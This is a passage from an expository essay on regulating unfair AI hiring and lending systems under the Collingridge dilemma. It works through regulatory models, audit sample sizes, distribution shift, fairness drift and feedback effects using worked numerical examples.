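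The regulator could also inspect the model before deployment, which lowers its utility by c, then allow the risky model if the data are encouraging and require the conservative one if they are not. Before subtracting c, its expected utility is ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × (−1) = 3 if the data are encouraging and 2 if they are discouraging. Its overall expected utility is ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2 − c, or 2.75 − c, which is better than having no rules if c is below 0.75.

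Finally, the regulator can keep the same rule but inspect only if the lender used the risky model and the economy turned out unstable. A lender that ignored discouraging data would certainly be inspected and end up with −6 instead of 1, so it complies. A lender that complies uses the risky model only after encouraging data, and the economy then turns out unstable one time in three. The chance of an inspection is therefore ¾ × ⅓ = ¼, and the regulator's expected utility is 2.75 − c/4. For any c below 3, this is better than having no rules.

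| Regime | Regulator's utility | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on using the training signal | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harsh penalty for bad outcomes (profit cut to −6) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Lighter penalty for bad outcomes (profit cut to 0) | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Inspection of every model before deployment | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Same rule, inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

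The lighter penalty does better than either kind of inspection. It leaves the risky model worthwhile after encouraging data but not after discouraging data, so the lender makes the regulator's preferred choice without anyone examining the model. Gillis and colleagues warn that this depends on discouraging data being a sure sign of trouble. If the economy still had a 40% chance of being stable after such data, the lender would expect 2.4 from the risky model under the lighter penalty and 2.2 from the conservative one, so it would choose the risky one. To deter it, the regulator would then need a penalty large enough to cause an actual loss, and a firm with limited liability may not have the money to pay. The case for inspection therefore depends on penalties being hard to set at the right level or hard to collect.

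Inspecting lenders only after bad outcomes also has a weakness. If the threat of inspection works, every lender the regulator inspects will have obeyed the rule. A regulator short of money would then be tempted to skip these inspections, and lenders who expected that would stop obeying. Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator can commit in advance to inspecting.

### Rule timing and scrutiny timing

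The last two regimes apply the same rule to the trained model and differ only in when the regulator checks it. Gillis and colleagues call the stage a rule governs its rule timing, and the stage at which someone checks compliance its scrutiny timing. Scrutiny can come later than the stage a rule governs but not earlier, which leaves six combinations. For the hotel software, they might look like this:

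| What the rule governs | Checked before training | Checked between training and deployment | Checked after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the data: the provider may not use applicants' postcodes | As a condition of a licence to begin | In a report filed before release | After rejected applicants complain |
| The trained model: it must be about as accurate for group B as for group A | Impossible | In test results filed before release | After the selection ratio falls below four-fifths |
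| Results in use: the selection ratio must stay above four-fifths | Impossible | Impossible | In a yearly count of applicants and hires |

This distinction matters for the dilemma because regulators can set a rule early and check compliance later. A provider that expects to be questioned later about how it chose its model has a reason to choose carefully now. Gillis and colleagues observe that disparate-impact law often works this way, since a disparity in results leads to questions about the screening tool behind it.

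Scrutiny after deployment prevents harm only by deterring firms, though. If a firm expects to escape notice, or to be out of business by the time an inspector arrives, the threat of punishment won't prevent the harm. Gillis and colleagues therefore favour scrutiny before deployment where regulators can't punish firms effectively afterwards.

### The stage Collingridge left out

A trained model that nobody has used yet fits neither Collingridge's early phase of ignorance nor his late phase of rigidity. An auditor can run it on thousands of test applications and record its outputs, yet it has harmed nobody and the provider can still replace it easily. At this point, an auditor could examine decisions such as the hotel provider's choice between two candidate models, one of them much less accurate for group B.

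Gillis and colleagues argue that human decision-making has no such stage, because nobody can fully describe in advance how a person will use their discretion. The hotel chain could test its recruiters on practice applications, but recruiters who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, and they may apply a different standard by the time real applications arrive.

Gillis and colleagues' closest comparison is to car safety, where officials certify a design before production and can recall cars already on the road. Certifying a prototype would not reveal harms that come from wide use, such as smog, and auditing a trained model would miss harms of this kind too.

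In the lender example, the regulator's utility is 2 with no rules and 2.75 with free inspection of the trained model. If everyone knew in advance how the economy would turn out, and the lender always used the model the regulator preferred, it would be ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5. Inspection therefore secures half of the possible gain, and the other half depends on how the economy turns out, which nobody can learn before deployment. The even split comes from the invented payoffs, but auditors could ask of any real system how much of its unfairness they could detect by inspecting the trained model and how much depends on what happens after deployment.

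The example is less useful for the control problem, because nobody in it can withdraw a model that has turned out badly. If the lender could switch to the conservative model as soon as the economy became unstable, the regulator's utility in those cases would rise from −1 to 2. These cases occur a quarter of the time, so an instant and free switch would be worth 0.75 on average, which is exactly the half that inspection can't secure. Corrigibility would then fully make up for the lack of foresight, as Collingridge hoped.

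### When the harm is a disparity between groups

For hiring software, the uncertain conditions are who applies, where employers set their cut-offs and what recruiters do with the scores, rather than the state of the economy. Some unfairness hardly depends on such conditions. Suppose the risky model has learned from biased ratings and harms group B in either economy, so the regulator's utility from it is always −1. The regulator then prefers the conservative model regardless of the training data. Banning the risky model without inspections would give the regulator a utility of 2, while inspecting every model would give it 2 − c. If regulators already know about a fault, a simple early rule is better than a sophisticated inspection. Inspection is most useful for faults whose seriousness becomes clear only once the firm has its data and its model.

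Disparities are also harder to detect than bad loans. A lender notices when borrowers stop paying, but the hotel chain may never learn that it rejected able applicants. Suppose the regulator in the original example detects a bad outcome only some of the time. After discouraging data, the lender can choose the conservative model and earn a certain 1, or choose the risky model and get 2 if the regulator misses the bad outcome and −6 if the regulator detects it. The threat deters the lender only if the chance of detection is above one in eight, or above one in two under the lighter penalty. If the auditor can judge the hotel chain's model only against the supervisors' biased ratings, the chance of detection may be zero, and then no threat of later inspection will work.

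False alarms also raise the expected cost of late scrutiny, which is the cost of an inspection multiplied by the chance that something triggers one (a quarter in the lender example). Suppose a selection ratio below four-fifths triggers an inspection, and an employer's true selection rate is 20% for both groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone will push the ratio below four-fifths a little more than 1% of the time. With 100 in each group, it will do so about 40% of the time. Late scrutiny therefore costs little when employers are large, but a regulator that relied on it for small employers would spend much of its budget inspecting fair systems.

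In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model discrimination as the harm. They conclude that the best regulation of private firms that might discriminate requires them to disclose their algorithms but places no other restriction on how they train them. They reason that biased data still contain useful information, so a concern for equity should change how people use a prediction, not how the algorithm makes it. In the hotel example, this would mean keeping the biased ratings and correcting for them when choosing whom to hire. That correction requires knowing roughly how biased the ratings are. Disclosing the algorithm would not reveal this, but re-rating a sample of employees at the data stage would.

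### What an inspector can miss

In the lender example, inspecting every model is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.75. Real inspections may be expensive because inspectors may need both the training data and the model. The model may also be too complex to understand fully, or the firm may withhold details to protect its intellectual property. Inspectors then have to work from a summary, and Gillis and colleagues show that the choice of summary matters. A summary that can't distinguish the risky model from the conservative one is useless to the lender's regulator, even if it reliably identifies the imprecise model.

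Likewise, a summary of the hotel software's overall accuracy would make the provider's two candidate models look nearly identical, while accuracy by group would show how badly one of them performs for group B. An inspector could find this without understanding how the models work, but would need to ask for accuracy by group. Gillis and colleagues also suggest stress tests, in which a regulator runs the model on hypothetical cases that the developer hasn't seen.

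When deployment conditions differ from the training data, test results predict outcomes less well, and outcomes are weaker evidence of whether the firm behaved well. Gillis and colleagues emphasise the second effect. They think checking results may be enough when conditions closely match the training data and penalties are effective, but that large differences strengthen the case for judging the trained model, since a firm shouldn't be punished for bad luck. This is fair to the firm, but a rejected applicant loses the same job whether the provider was careless or unlucky.

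Gillis and colleagues make two simplifications that matter especially for fairness. They take the training data as given, though they acknowledge that fairness can depend as much on which data a firm obtains as on how it trains the model. An inspector who checked only whether the provider had made the best use of the supervisors' ratings could approve a model that perfectly reproduced the supervisors' bias. Gillis and colleagues also treat the developer and the user as one firm, which leaves out faults such as the recruiters' overrides.

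### Waiting to learn and using to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might prove harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, the harm will emerge at some random time, and some industries will then be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology when

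gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which the harm would emerge if it is harmful, η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and L is the loss from being stuck with the technology.

The factors μ and η correspond to the two halves of the dilemma. If people knew that the technology was safe, μ would be zero, and if every industry could switch back, η would be zero. In either case the right-hand side would be zero, and an industry should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive than the old one. In this model, as in Collingridge's argument, uncertainty is a reason for delay only when mistakes are hard to undo.

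When both factors are positive, Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, because each year without harm makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. Their example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and assumes that any harm would take an average of 20 years to emerge and that half the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop. After 20 years without harm, the estimated chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement justifies more delay because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm.

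In this model, people learn as time passes, however few industries use the technology. Gans (2025) questions that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He argues that if people discover harms only through real use, the case for faster adoption is generally stronger, and stronger still if adoption is reversible.

A numerical version of his model shows why. Suppose that hiring software, if every employer used it, would bring benefits of $10 million in each of two periods. There is an even chance that it is harmful, in which case it would also do $21 million of damage in each period. The expected loss is $0.5 million per period, so a regulator who couldn't learn anything more would keep it off the market. But suppose that full use in the first period would reveal whether the software is harmful, and that the regulator could then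 withdraw it. The first period still has an expected loss of $0.5 million. The second has an expected gain of $5 million, because there is an even chance that the software turns out to be safe and brings $10 million, and the regulator withdraws it otherwise. Without discounting, the total expected gain is $4.5 million, so the regulator should allow full use immediately.

If nobody could withdraw the software, full use would lose $1 million on average over the two periods. The regulator would do best to allow it in about 45% of the market, for an expected gain of about $0.6 million, because Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the market using the technology. When adoption is irreversible, the opportunity to learn from use leads a pessimistic regulator to allow more of it and an optimistic one to allow less. If people can learn in a laboratory instead, they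 have no reason to speed up adoption, and an optimist facing an irreversible choice has a reason to wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman found.

### Which assumptions fit unfair hiring software?

The disagreement depends on whether people must use a technology to learn about its harms, and whether they can stop using it afterwards. For hiring software, both answers depend on the fault. Biased ratings and poor accuracy for group B fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, since auditors can find them before anyone uses the software. The fit is imperfect because waiting alone doesn't reveal these faults, so someone has to audit for them. The recruiters' overrides fit Gans's assumption that people learn about harms through use. Gans expects laboratory tests to work less well when AI interacts with human behaviour, because people respond in different ways.

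Even where learning requires use, it may not require much. The hotel chain with 1,000 applicants from each group could detect a sizeable disparity whether it was the software's only customer or one of a thousand, because detection depends on the number of applicants rather than the software's share of the market. The case for speed is therefore weaker for a single hiring system than in Gans's model. Gans himself recommended small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage, in a newspaper-style article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). His original assumption better fits harms that appear only with wide adoption, such as the same applicants being rejected by every hotel in a city.

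Both models treat an absence of bad news as good news, which is reasonable only if someone is checking for problems. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 20% chance that its software discriminates, and a year passes without complaint. If the employer also ran an audit that had a 90% chance of catching the problem and found nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. If there was only a 10% chance that anyone would have noticed, it falls to just over 18%. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study how a lack of bad news can mislead a firm. As long as nothing goes wrong, the firm grows more confident and keeps expanding, even though a more cautious regulator with the same information would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit on development or deployment that the regulator raises or lowers as it learns more. For hiring software, a regulator could cap how many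 applicants a new system may assess until its provider reports results by group.

None of these models accounts in much detail for who bears the losses while learning takes place. If the benefits in the $10 million example go to employers and the damage falls on applicants, employers expect to gain $15 million over the two periods and applicants expect to lose $10.5 million. That is a net gain of $4.5 million, but withdrawing the software after the first period doesn't return the jobs that applicants have already lost.

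Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that charging developers for the harm their systems turn out to cause is an effective remedy if developers and society agree about the risks, but not if developers are more optimistic. Suppose the provider of the hiring software thinks the chance of harm is 20% when it is really 50%. It expects to pay $4.2 million for the first period instead of $10.5 million, so it releases the software to everyone. The regulator can't easily correct for this with a higher charge, because it doesn't know what the provider believes.

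Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator should instead decide whether a system needs a trial on a limited number of users, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. For hiring software, a trial would limit how many applicants could be harmed while the regulator learns about the software, but those in the trial would still bear that risk. Guerreiro and colleagues set this aside by assuming that governments can redistribute the gains however they like. A regulator without that power could have employers run the software in the background while people make the decisions. That would show whom the software would have rejected, though not how recruiters would have responded to its scores.

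### An industry that grows while regulators learn

In the models discussed so far, the chance of reversing adoption is fixed. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that it falls over time for political reasons. He builds on Gans's assumption that policymakers learn about AI only as the industry grows, and adds that a growing industry gains political power, which it can use to block regulation. Policymakers therefore have to learn which rules they need before the industry is strong enough to block those rules.

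Callander makes his argument without equations, but it is easy to add to the earlier example. Suppose the chance of the industry blocking a withdrawal equals the share of the market using its software. With full use, the industry always succeeds, so the regulator discovers any harm but can't act on it, and the expected loss is $1 million. The regulator now does best by allowing the software in about 55% of the market, for an expected gain of about $1.3 million, compared with $4.5 million when withdrawal was always possible. The difference is what the industry's political power costs society, even when the regulator anticipates it and limits adoption.

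This is a version of Collingridge's control problem in which the obstacle is lobbying rather than the expense of replacing the technology. Callander argues that an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can influence and where, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money it has. By these standards, job applicants would be a weak opposing interest group, because they are scattered and stop being applicants once they find work.

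Callander also describes how politics can entrench a particular design. The first successful firms lobby for standards that suit their own products, and later firms copy those products to avoid violating the standards. In hiring, an early vendor might persuade lawmakers to define a fair system as one that passes the selection-ratio audit its product already passes.

To slow the growth of industry power, Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency in advance, or keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. The first is already partly in place for hiring, because Title VII and the EEOC existed long before the software did. Vendors who want weaker rules therefore have to undo existing law, not just prevent new law. But the planned withdrawal of the EEOC's guidelines shows that giving an agency authority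 early doesn't guarantee that it will keep its rules.

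## Experiments on what can be known before deployment

Gans thought people have to use a technology to discover its harms, while Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that waiting is enough. Researchers can test part of this question for fairness. They measure a model's unfairness on the data its developers had, measure it again on other people, in other places or in later years, and check how well the first result predicted the second. These experiments mainly address the knowledge problem. They show little about the control problem because hardly any of the models were used to make decisions about people.

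### What tests on existing data find

Underrepresentation of a group in the training data is the easiest fault to find. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, describe a check that divides a group's share of the training data by its share of the population the system will serve. Group B supplied 10% of the hotel chain's records and makes up 50% of its applicants, so its ratio is 0.2, compared with 1.8 for group A. The provider can calculate this before training a model if it knows what share of applicants each group will make up.

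Skewed labels take more effort to detect. A gap between groups in supervisors' ratings doesn't prove that the supervisors are biased, because it could reflect a real difference in performance, so an auditor needs a second measure of performance. Ahmad and colleagues cite a well-known 2019 study by Obermeyer and others of a widely used American health-risk score. The score used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system spends less on them for similar levels of illness. The score was already in use when the study found this, but comparing it with patients' health required only medical records.

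Auditors can find unequal error rates with held-out data, records that the developer sets aside during training and uses only for testing. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups in how often models misread held-out chest X-rays. A gap that wide shows up in a small sample. Testing about 100 people from each group would probably reveal the gap in the hotel provider's first candidate model, which was right for 86% of group A and 70% of group B.

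Developers often skip such tests, so some of their ignorance before deployment is due to neglect. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 clinical studies, of which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness metric.

### How many people an audit needs

Smaller gaps are much harder to find. Before an audit, statisticians usually fix two risks. At 5% significance, the audit raises a false alarm one time in twenty when the groups' true rates are equal. At 80% power, it detects a real gap of the chosen size four times in five. If the groups are the same size, the number of people needed in each is

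n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. For selection rates of 20% and 16%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) / 0.0016, or about 1,450 people in each group. With only 1,000 in each, as in the hotel example, an audit would miss a true gap of this size more than a third of the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap between 20% and 18% would take about 6,000 people in each group.

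Groups are rarely the same size. If k people from group A apply for every one from group B, the number needed from group B is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is now group A's rate and p₂ is group B's. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, k is 19 and the audit needs about 700 people from group B. That is fewer than before, because the large number from group A makes its rate more certain. But finding 700 people from group B means collecting about 14,000 applications in total, compared with 2,900 when the groups are equal. (A common variant of the formula gives nearly 16,000.) A chain that receives 500 applications a week would need more than six months.

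The auditor needs even more applications to check intersecting groups, such as older women in group B. Suppose applicants in both groups are evenly divided by sex and by whether they are over 40, which makes eight subgroups. Each of the four in group B has 1.25% of all applicants. To compare one of them with one of the four in group A, the auditor needs about 56,000 applications, or more than two years' worth. Comparing seven subgroups with the eighth also creates seven chances of a false alarm. If the auditor guards against this by dividing the 5% risk among the seven tests, the total rises to about 89,000.

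Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that audits with a fixed threshold, such as four-fifths, often flag noise in small intersecting groups and miss significant disparities in larger ones. He proposes that auditors calculate the smallest disparity they could detect for each group size. He calls the range below it a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject the assumption that the system is fair. If 100 people apply from each group and the chain selects 20% of group A, an audit has at least an 80% chance of detecting the gap only if group B's true selection rate is about 7% or lower. Finding no disparity in an audit of this size is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

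This limit doesn't necessarily favour late audits. After deployment, an auditor has to wait for people to apply. Before deployment, a provider with several customers can pool their old records and draw 1,450 people from each group, if the records exist and the customers agree to share them.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

A held-out test shows how a model performs on cases like those in its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how much such a test can miss in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values. The copies did about equally well on held-out data. The researchers then ran stress tests, each aimed at one aspect of a model's behaviour.

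In one experiment, researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and then made 20 models from each copy by training it further to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the 100 resulting models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The researchers then checked how closely the difference between the two ratings for each job tracked the percentage of workers in that job in the United States who are women. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its correlation. Some models treated "man" and "receptionist" as almost contradictory.

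D'Amour and colleagues found weaker signs of the same problem in medicine. Ten models for classifying skin conditions, again identical except for the seed, varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. The variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one skin type, and the researchers described that result as exploratory.

BERT is tiny by today's standards, so these figures are dated, but the reasoning does not depend on a model's size. If the training data fit several patterns equally well, chance may decide which one the model learns. An audit of one trained model therefore doesn't cover others produced by the same method, and a provider that retrains its software every month can't rely on last month's result. The stress tests took place entirely in the laboratory, so anyone could have discovered the gender associations before deployment, but only by thinking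 to look for them.

### Models in new hospitals

Distribution shift can change a fairness result even when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the patient characteristic they examined. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For models that detect a disease, their fairness metric compares how often the model misses it in each patient group.

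Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but their fairness was far less predictable. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, compared by age, the correlation was 0.98, so the Boston test predicted fairness elsewhere very well. For a collapsed lung, compared by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and weak in another three. The Boston test was useful for the other eight, but a developer with only the Boston data could not have known which eight those were.

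One of their examples went the other way, from California to Boston. In California, a model that identifies healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men, having risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

The Boston hospital could have found this out by running the model on its old X-rays, without putting any patients at risk. If the model wrongly cleared about 20% of sick men, the formula above implies that the hospital would need about 2,600 sick patients of each sex. Getting the right records resolves this kind of ignorance, but only 24% of published studies test their algorithms on outside groups of patients, according to *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*.

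Developers without outside data can still improve how they choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing one using only data from its training site. Choosing a model whose internal features revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap. So some early measurements predict later fairness better than early fairness metrics do.

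*The Case for Local AI Development*, a 2026 article about screening former miners in southern Africa for lung disease, warns that imaging models are still less accurate and less fair on populations they weren't trained on, and that marginalised groups usually suffer most. Ahmad and colleagues add that even the direction of a bias can differ between countries, and that most large studies use American or western European data.

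For hiring software, the customer's past applications are the equivalent of the old X-rays. A provider that trained its model on one hotel chain's staff could run the model on a second chain's past applications before the sale and calculate the selection ratio at the second chain's cut-off. The provider would learn less about the able applicants whom the second chain had rejected.

### Fairness drift

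A model can also become less fair in the place where its developers tested it. In 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* gave an early definition of fairness drift as a decline or change in performance that differs between groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements, based on records of 1.74 million operations at American veterans' hospitals.

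The researchers trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models on every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. They also ran a second version of each model, updated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates across all patients.

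The results depended on the outcome, the group and the metric. For hospital readmission, overall performance declined but the gaps between Black and White patients stayed stable. In 2013, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Over the following decade, its accuracy fell for both groups, but more for Black patients, and a new gap emerged. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close that gap.

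The comparison by sex shows why an auditor has to choose a metric before looking for drift. In 2013 all three models were more accurate for women, by 9 to 12.5 points, and this difference later grew. Yet the pneumonia model also missed a larger share of pneumonia cases in women than in men, by 18 points. The gap between the sexes in how well its predicted risks matched actual rates narrowed over time, but only because the match got worse for men. Updating the model helped men more than women and kept that gap open.

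Davis and colleagues ran their models on old records, so the models can't have caused the drift by influencing treatment. The drift came from changes in patients and medical practice. An auditor in 2013 could not have had records from 2023, no matter how much access the hospitals gave, so this is the kind of ignorance Collingridge described. It's a fairly mild case, though, because anyone can foresee that conditions will change and arrange to test again, even without knowing which group will lose out.

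The study also provides some evidence on the control problem. The updates were technically easy because most of the work was automatic, but those aimed at overall performance repaired some fairness gaps, left others unchanged and widened a few. Switching a model off may be simpler. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis detection model that produced 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic, and say that its users temporarily disabled it.

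### When a fair rule changes the people it applies to

Some effects do not exist until a system has made decisions and people have lived with them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness rule. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. Someone who repays with probability ρ can therefore expect a change of

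75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above two-thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money on average only if ρ is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit will then refuse everyone whose score a loan would be likely to lower, along with some people whom a loan would probably help.

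Now suppose a rule requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Group A has 9,000 people, of whom 7,200 have a 90% chance of repaying and 1,800 have a 50% chance. Group B has 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 90% chance, 200 have a 70% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. The bank approves the safest borrowers first. In the table, one unit is the bank's profit on a repaid loan.

| Share of group B approved | Average change in group B's scores | Bank's profit from group B |
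|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | 100 |
| 40% | +12 | 0 |
| 60% | +4.5 | −300 |
| 80% | −3 | −600 |

Without the rule, the bank approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. With it, the most profitable common rate is 80%, because the bank earns far more from group A, the larger group, than it loses on group B. The ratio of approval rates rises from 0.25 to 1, but group B's average credit score falls, which an auditor who checked only approvals would miss.

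Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent more cautiously and the harm disappeared. Equalising approvals only among people who would repay did not lower the average in either case. They also found that equal approval rates are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. The hotel supervisors' ratings contain that kind of error, so a harmful result in lending may not hold for hiring.

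Before lending began, the bank could have predicted the fall in scores from repayment rates and the scoring rules, but nobody could have measured it. Liu and colleagues argue that people need a model of such delayed effects to foresee what a fairness rule will do. The forecast's accuracy would depend on its assumptions, and their model covers only one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan does an applicant no harm.

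### What later work on feedback has found

Later researchers have studied the process over longer periods. *FairSense* (2025) describes simulating the feedback between a model and its surroundings at the design stage, and gives the example of a lending model that approves both groups equally at first but becomes unfair as one group's credit scores fall. The size of the effect depends on factors such as how many points a borrower loses for defaulting and where the lender sets its cut-off. A developer could vary these factors in a simulation, but testing on held-out data would not show their effects.

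People may also change whether they apply. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which a group that sees many refusals applies less often. They trained an automated lender to approve equal shares of the creditworthy applicants in each group. It met this target early, then behaved like a profit-maximizing lender. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to close the gap in the groups' wealth lent to nearly everyone and earned two-thirds of the maximum profit.

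Discouraged applicants can make an unfair system look fairer by dropping out. Suppose 200 people in group B, all of whom the hotel chain would have rejected, stop applying. The chain still selects 160 people from group B, so no one in the group is better off. But those 160 now come from 800 applicants instead of 1,000, so the group's selection rate rises from 16% to 20% and the selection ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.

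Palit and colleagues explain why ordinary datasets can't reveal such effects. A lender's records come from a single approval rule, so they don't show how people would have responded to another one. Finding out directly would mean trying different rules on real borrowers, including rules that researchers expect to do harm, which would be hard to defend ethically. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines a related gap in the data, since lenders learn whether people repay only if they approve them. In its simulations, algorithms designed to be fair did no better across the whole population than one with no fairness goal. The paper's own method did as well on fairness as a baseline that could see every outcome, so better statistical methods may remove part of this ignorance.

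Feedback can also favour fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a fairer lending rule also benefits the lender. A borrower with a 79% chance of repaying falls just below the 80% at which the bank breaks even, so the bank loses 0.05 units on average by lending to her. If she repays and her chance of repaying next time rises to 84%, a second loan is worth 0.2 units to the bank, or about 0.16 after allowing for the chance that she defaults on the first. Using the same kind of American credit-score data as Liu and colleagues, they found that once people's scores had changed, policies that gave fairness only a little weight did worse than some that gave it more.

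The two sets of results are compatible. In the table above, group B gains when the bank raises its approval rate from 20% to 40%, and loses when the rate rises further to 80%. Whether a fairness rule helps therefore depends on how much it changes the approval rate and how much each repayment or default changes a borrower's prospects.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that when a lender judges its model by how accurately it predicts repayment, the results can improve because some borrowers have defaulted, become worse risks and are now easier to classify. An audit of a system in use could therefore find fewer errors while the people it assesses are getting poorer. All this work on feedback uses simulations, so it shows that such effects are possible and what they depend on, but not how large they are for any real lender or employer.

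### General-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may not know what people will use it for. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that fairness depends on context, and such a model has no settled context during training. They also say that researchers don't yet understand well how bias in an underlying model affects the systems that other firms build on it. One of their examples is speech recognition that makes more mistakes with some groups' speech. The consequences of those mistakes depend on how the transcripts are used, such as whether a court adds them to its official records.

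Developers often test such models with bias benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that measure how often a model favours stereotypes. The scores can vary even between copies of a model that differ only in their random seeds. When D'Amour and colleagues ran one of these benchmarks on their five such copies of BERT, the overall scores varied by 3.35 points, which was more than the difference between the top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the time.

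Even a stable score on a benchmark of this kind may not show whether a model ranks job applicants fairly. The benchmark tests how a model chooses between ways of completing a sentence, whereas hotel hiring software uses the model to rank hundreds of résumés against a job description. That ranking might depend on names, gaps in employment or turns of phrase that the benchmark never includes. A model could avoid stereotyped sentences and still rank one group lower, or choose stereotyped sentences and rank the groups equally. A more realistic test would use the provider's instructions, job descriptions and cut-off, with pairs of résumés that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group.

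Such a test would partly overcome the sample-size limit, because the provider could write thousands of pairs. But invented résumés show only how the model responds to the detail that differs within each pair. Real applicants from two groups may differ in schooling, work history and style at once, so the provider would also need real applications.

Some companies can foresee uses of a model that others can't. The company that trained the general-purpose model may not know that anyone will use it to rank receptionists. The provider of the hotel software knows this from the start and can test that use before making a sale, but it can't retrain the underlying model. Collingridge thought control requires both knowledge of a technology's effects and the ability to change it, but here the provider has the knowledge and the model's developer has the ability.

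Raman and colleagues therefore recommend that providers of general-purpose models disclose whom they serve, and that firms deploying the models test them in their own settings. They prefer this to requiring the underlying model to meet a fixed ratio such as four-fifths. Disclosure would help both sides only if it led them to exchange results. It would also miss uses that begin later, such as the hotel chain ranking its own receptionists for promotion with software the provider had tested only on new applicants.

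### Sorting unfairness by when people can know about it

The experiments suggest a division according to the data an auditor needs.

| When people can know | Examples from hiring | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A group missing from the records, biased ratings, large gaps in accuracy, stereotyped associations | Training data, a second set of ratings, held-out records, stress tests |
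| Before deployment, but only with deployment-like data | A model that is fair at one chain and unfair at another, a low selection ratio at a particular cut-off, a general-purpose model's ranking of real résumés | The customer's past applications, or a trial run in the background |
| Only in use | Recruiters' overrides, fairness drift, discouraged applicants, effects on later careers | Records of real decisions over months or years |

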